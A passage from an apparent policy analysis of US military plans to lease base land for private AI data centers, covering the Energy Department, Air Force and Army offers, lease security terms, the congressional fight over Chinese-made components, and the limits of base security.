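If the campus were instead at the edge of the base, a new buyer could get as close to it as the LLC is today. CFIUS could review that purchase if the Treasury had listed the base and no exception applied, even if its jurisdiction extended only one mile from the base. The developer would still have to watch for nearby sales and report them.

Cables, pipes and power lines still have to cross the fence. At Edwards, high-voltage equipment is immediately outside the fence line, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*. A neighbor who couldn't see the campus might still reach its power supply or fiber, so the developer would have to check each parcel along the routes outside the base, as it would for a private site.

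### The offers so far

On January 14, 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to pick sites for private AI data centers. Companies that leased the land would have had to follow federal guidelines on cyber, supply-chain and physical security. President Trump revoked that order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with his own, which also directed the military to lease suitable base land. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* traces the Air Force's search to an order Trump issued in January 2025, but that order set general AI policy and didn't mention land.

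The day after the July order, the Energy Department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The sites are large, and the Idaho laboratory alone covers about 890 square miles.

| Offer | Land | Lease and size | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Four sites | Private developers build and pay | Department aimed for operation by the end of 2027 |
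| Air Force, October 2025 | About 3,100 acres on five bases | Up to 50 years; at least $500 million and 100 megawatts | Choices due in January 2026 |
| Air Force, Alaska, 2026 | 12 parcels on three bases | Private developers build and pay | Land offered |
| Army, first round | Fort Bliss, Texas, and Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | 50 years | Developers chosen conditionally in March 2026 |
| Army, November 2026 | Nine bases in nine states | 25 years, with possible extension; a power plant is required | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

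*Air Force planning to lease land at bases* (Mesch, 2025) lists the first five bases as Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey and Robins in Georgia. AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers* gives the minimum sizes. A gigawatt campus like the one in the worked example would have ten times the minimum power.

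The Army initially considered pitches for four installations, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. In March 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss and CyrusOne, a data center operator backed by the investment firm KKR, for Dugway. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that each project should bring in billions of dollars. The selections began exclusive negotiations but did not grant final leases. The developers will finance, build, run and eventually dismantle the data centers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*.

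*The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reported in June that a separate call for industry ideas drew 200 proposals. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists the sites in the November offer as Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Pine Bluff Arsenal and three Army depots. No campus built under any of these offers is publicly known to be running.

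### What tenants have to accept

The demands the military services have emphasized in public concern money, energy and water. In its November offer, the Army ruled out proposals for a data center without a power plant (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). It also wants developers to avoid drawing on aquifers. If the grid fails, the leased site must restore power within an hour and be able to sustain it for at least 14 days.

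That last requirement would protect a campus against sabotage of the grid, but it would be hard to meet. A one-gigawatt campus uses 336 million kilowatt-hours in 14 days, and diesel generators would burn about 24 million gallons of fuel to produce that much. A gas plant on the base is more practical, but unless the operator stored gas on site, a saboteur could shut the plant down by breaking the pipeline outside the fence.

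The security terms are less settled. Trump's July order made base leases subject to security considerations without specifying them. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the military to consider the energy needs of data centers on bases, while its AI security rules cover systems the military uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act also requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. The Air Force may buy services from the data centers, but its leases are for commercial use, so a tenant that never sold to the military could probably stay outside the AI rules.

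Representative John Garamendi's *Amendment to H.R. 8800* would require the Pentagon to certify each commercial data center agreement to Congress 90 days before signing it. In June 2026, House appropriators added language to their defense spending bill that requires scrutiny of data centers planned on bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). For now, protection depends largely on what each military service writes into each lease.

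A careful lease would require the tenant to disclose its owners and any later change in them, since a fund that owns a data center can have foreign partners. It would also let the base reject subtenants, inspect equipment and see who holds administrator accounts. These terms would also protect an AI company that rents space from the tenant. The military's general leasing law lets the government revoke a lease at any time unless it waives that right, so a developer spending billions should insist on a waiver.

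### The dispute over foreign-made parts

In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee added an amendment by Representative Cory Mills of Florida to its fiscal 2027 defense bill. It would bar companies that lease military land from installing or operating data center equipment that contains circuit boards, advanced semiconductors, chipsets or other components that the Pentagon considers a security risk because of where they are made, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). Mills presented it as a way to keep Chinese components out of data centers on bases, Quesada (2026) reported in *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*. Circuit-board makers, which could gain orders from the amendment, supported it.

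The amendment would close a gap in existing law. Starting in January 2027, the U.S. Code's *Additional requirements pertaining to printed circuit boards* will ban the Pentagon from buying circuit boards from countries including China. The ban doesn't cover a private company that buys servers for a building it has put up on leased land.

The Army objected at once. A senior official told reporters in early June that American industry doesn't yet make some of the necessary components, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026). That is plausible, since almost every server, network switch and cooling controller contains circuit boards, and China makes more than half of the world's supply while the United States makes only about 4 percent. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued later that month that such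 limits would strain the supply chain and discourage companies from working with the military, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims* (2026).

The White House took a milder position in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), dated July 21. It asked to work with Congress so that the "immediate and broad restrictions" would not deter private investment. That wording leaves room for a slower start or a shorter list of parts. The House passed the bill that week with the clause still in it, by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026).

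The Army then warned that the clause endangered more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment. That is much less than the billions expected at Fort Bliss and Dugway alone, so the figure may cover only some of the projects. The Army may have expected to lose the money at its own depots and arsenals, which the White House statement mentions. The estimate comes from an agency that wants the investment.

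The final defense act had apparently not settled the matter by early December. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions on October 6, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sent the negotiators its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The negotiators could keep the clause, drop it, delay it or narrow it to the riskiest parts.

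An Army official quoted by Federal News Network said Congress should encourage companies "to build on secure federal land" instead of driving them away. This is a reasonable argument for protecting the data center, because a company that found the clause too expensive could install the same equipment on private land with weaker guards. But it is a weak argument for protecting the base, because a hidden radio in a Chinese-made controller is a bigger danger to the base from inside its fence than from 12 miles away. President Biden made MineOne remove its equipment from land outside a missile base, so similar parts inside a base deserve at least as much concern.

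A ban on every Chinese circuit board is still a blunt way to reduce that danger, because a bare board is mostly copper and resin, and a spy has more to gain from the chips, firmware and radios it carries. A narrower rule could cover devices that can transmit data or be updated remotely. Negotiators could also require inspections, which would help even where there is no American supplier.

### What a base can't keep out

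A gigawatt campus needs a large construction crew, and later a steady stream of technicians for its chips, cooling and power equipment. The gate check would cover them, but it doesn't screen for foreign recruitment. Military staff can be recruited too. In 2025 a former Army sergeant who had served at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, one of the nine bases in the November offer, pleaded guilty to trying to give defense information to China. An operator that moved onto a base would still need its own vetting, escorts and access logs.

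Many customers would use the servers remotely and never pass through the gate. An operator that rents out servers may have users all over the world, and one that rents out racks may let staff from several companies into the same hall. Operators can limit both in their contracts, but they could do the same on private land.

A base may also attract attention that a private campus would avoid, because foreign intelligence services already watch bases closely. A data center would give someone like the photographer at Whiteman Air Force Base a second reason to come, and its contractors would give him more people to approach near the base. In wartime, an adversary could target the base and the data center together, as Iran's threat against the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi suggests. Such an attack is much less likely on American soil, though Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases shows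 that it is possible.

The fence also does not stop hackers or an insider with network access, such as Linwei Ding at Google. Microsoft reported in 2023 that Volt Typhoon had targeted critical infrastructure in Guam, where the United States has major bases. The bases may have been the reason for the attack, and their guards could not stop it.

No public evidence yet shows how well a base protects a commercial AI campus, so the case for building on a base rests on the distance calculations and on experience with other sites. As with buying out the LLC, the developer should pay extra for a base lease only if the campus will be an isolated site for training its most advanced models and the lease places the halls well inside the fence.
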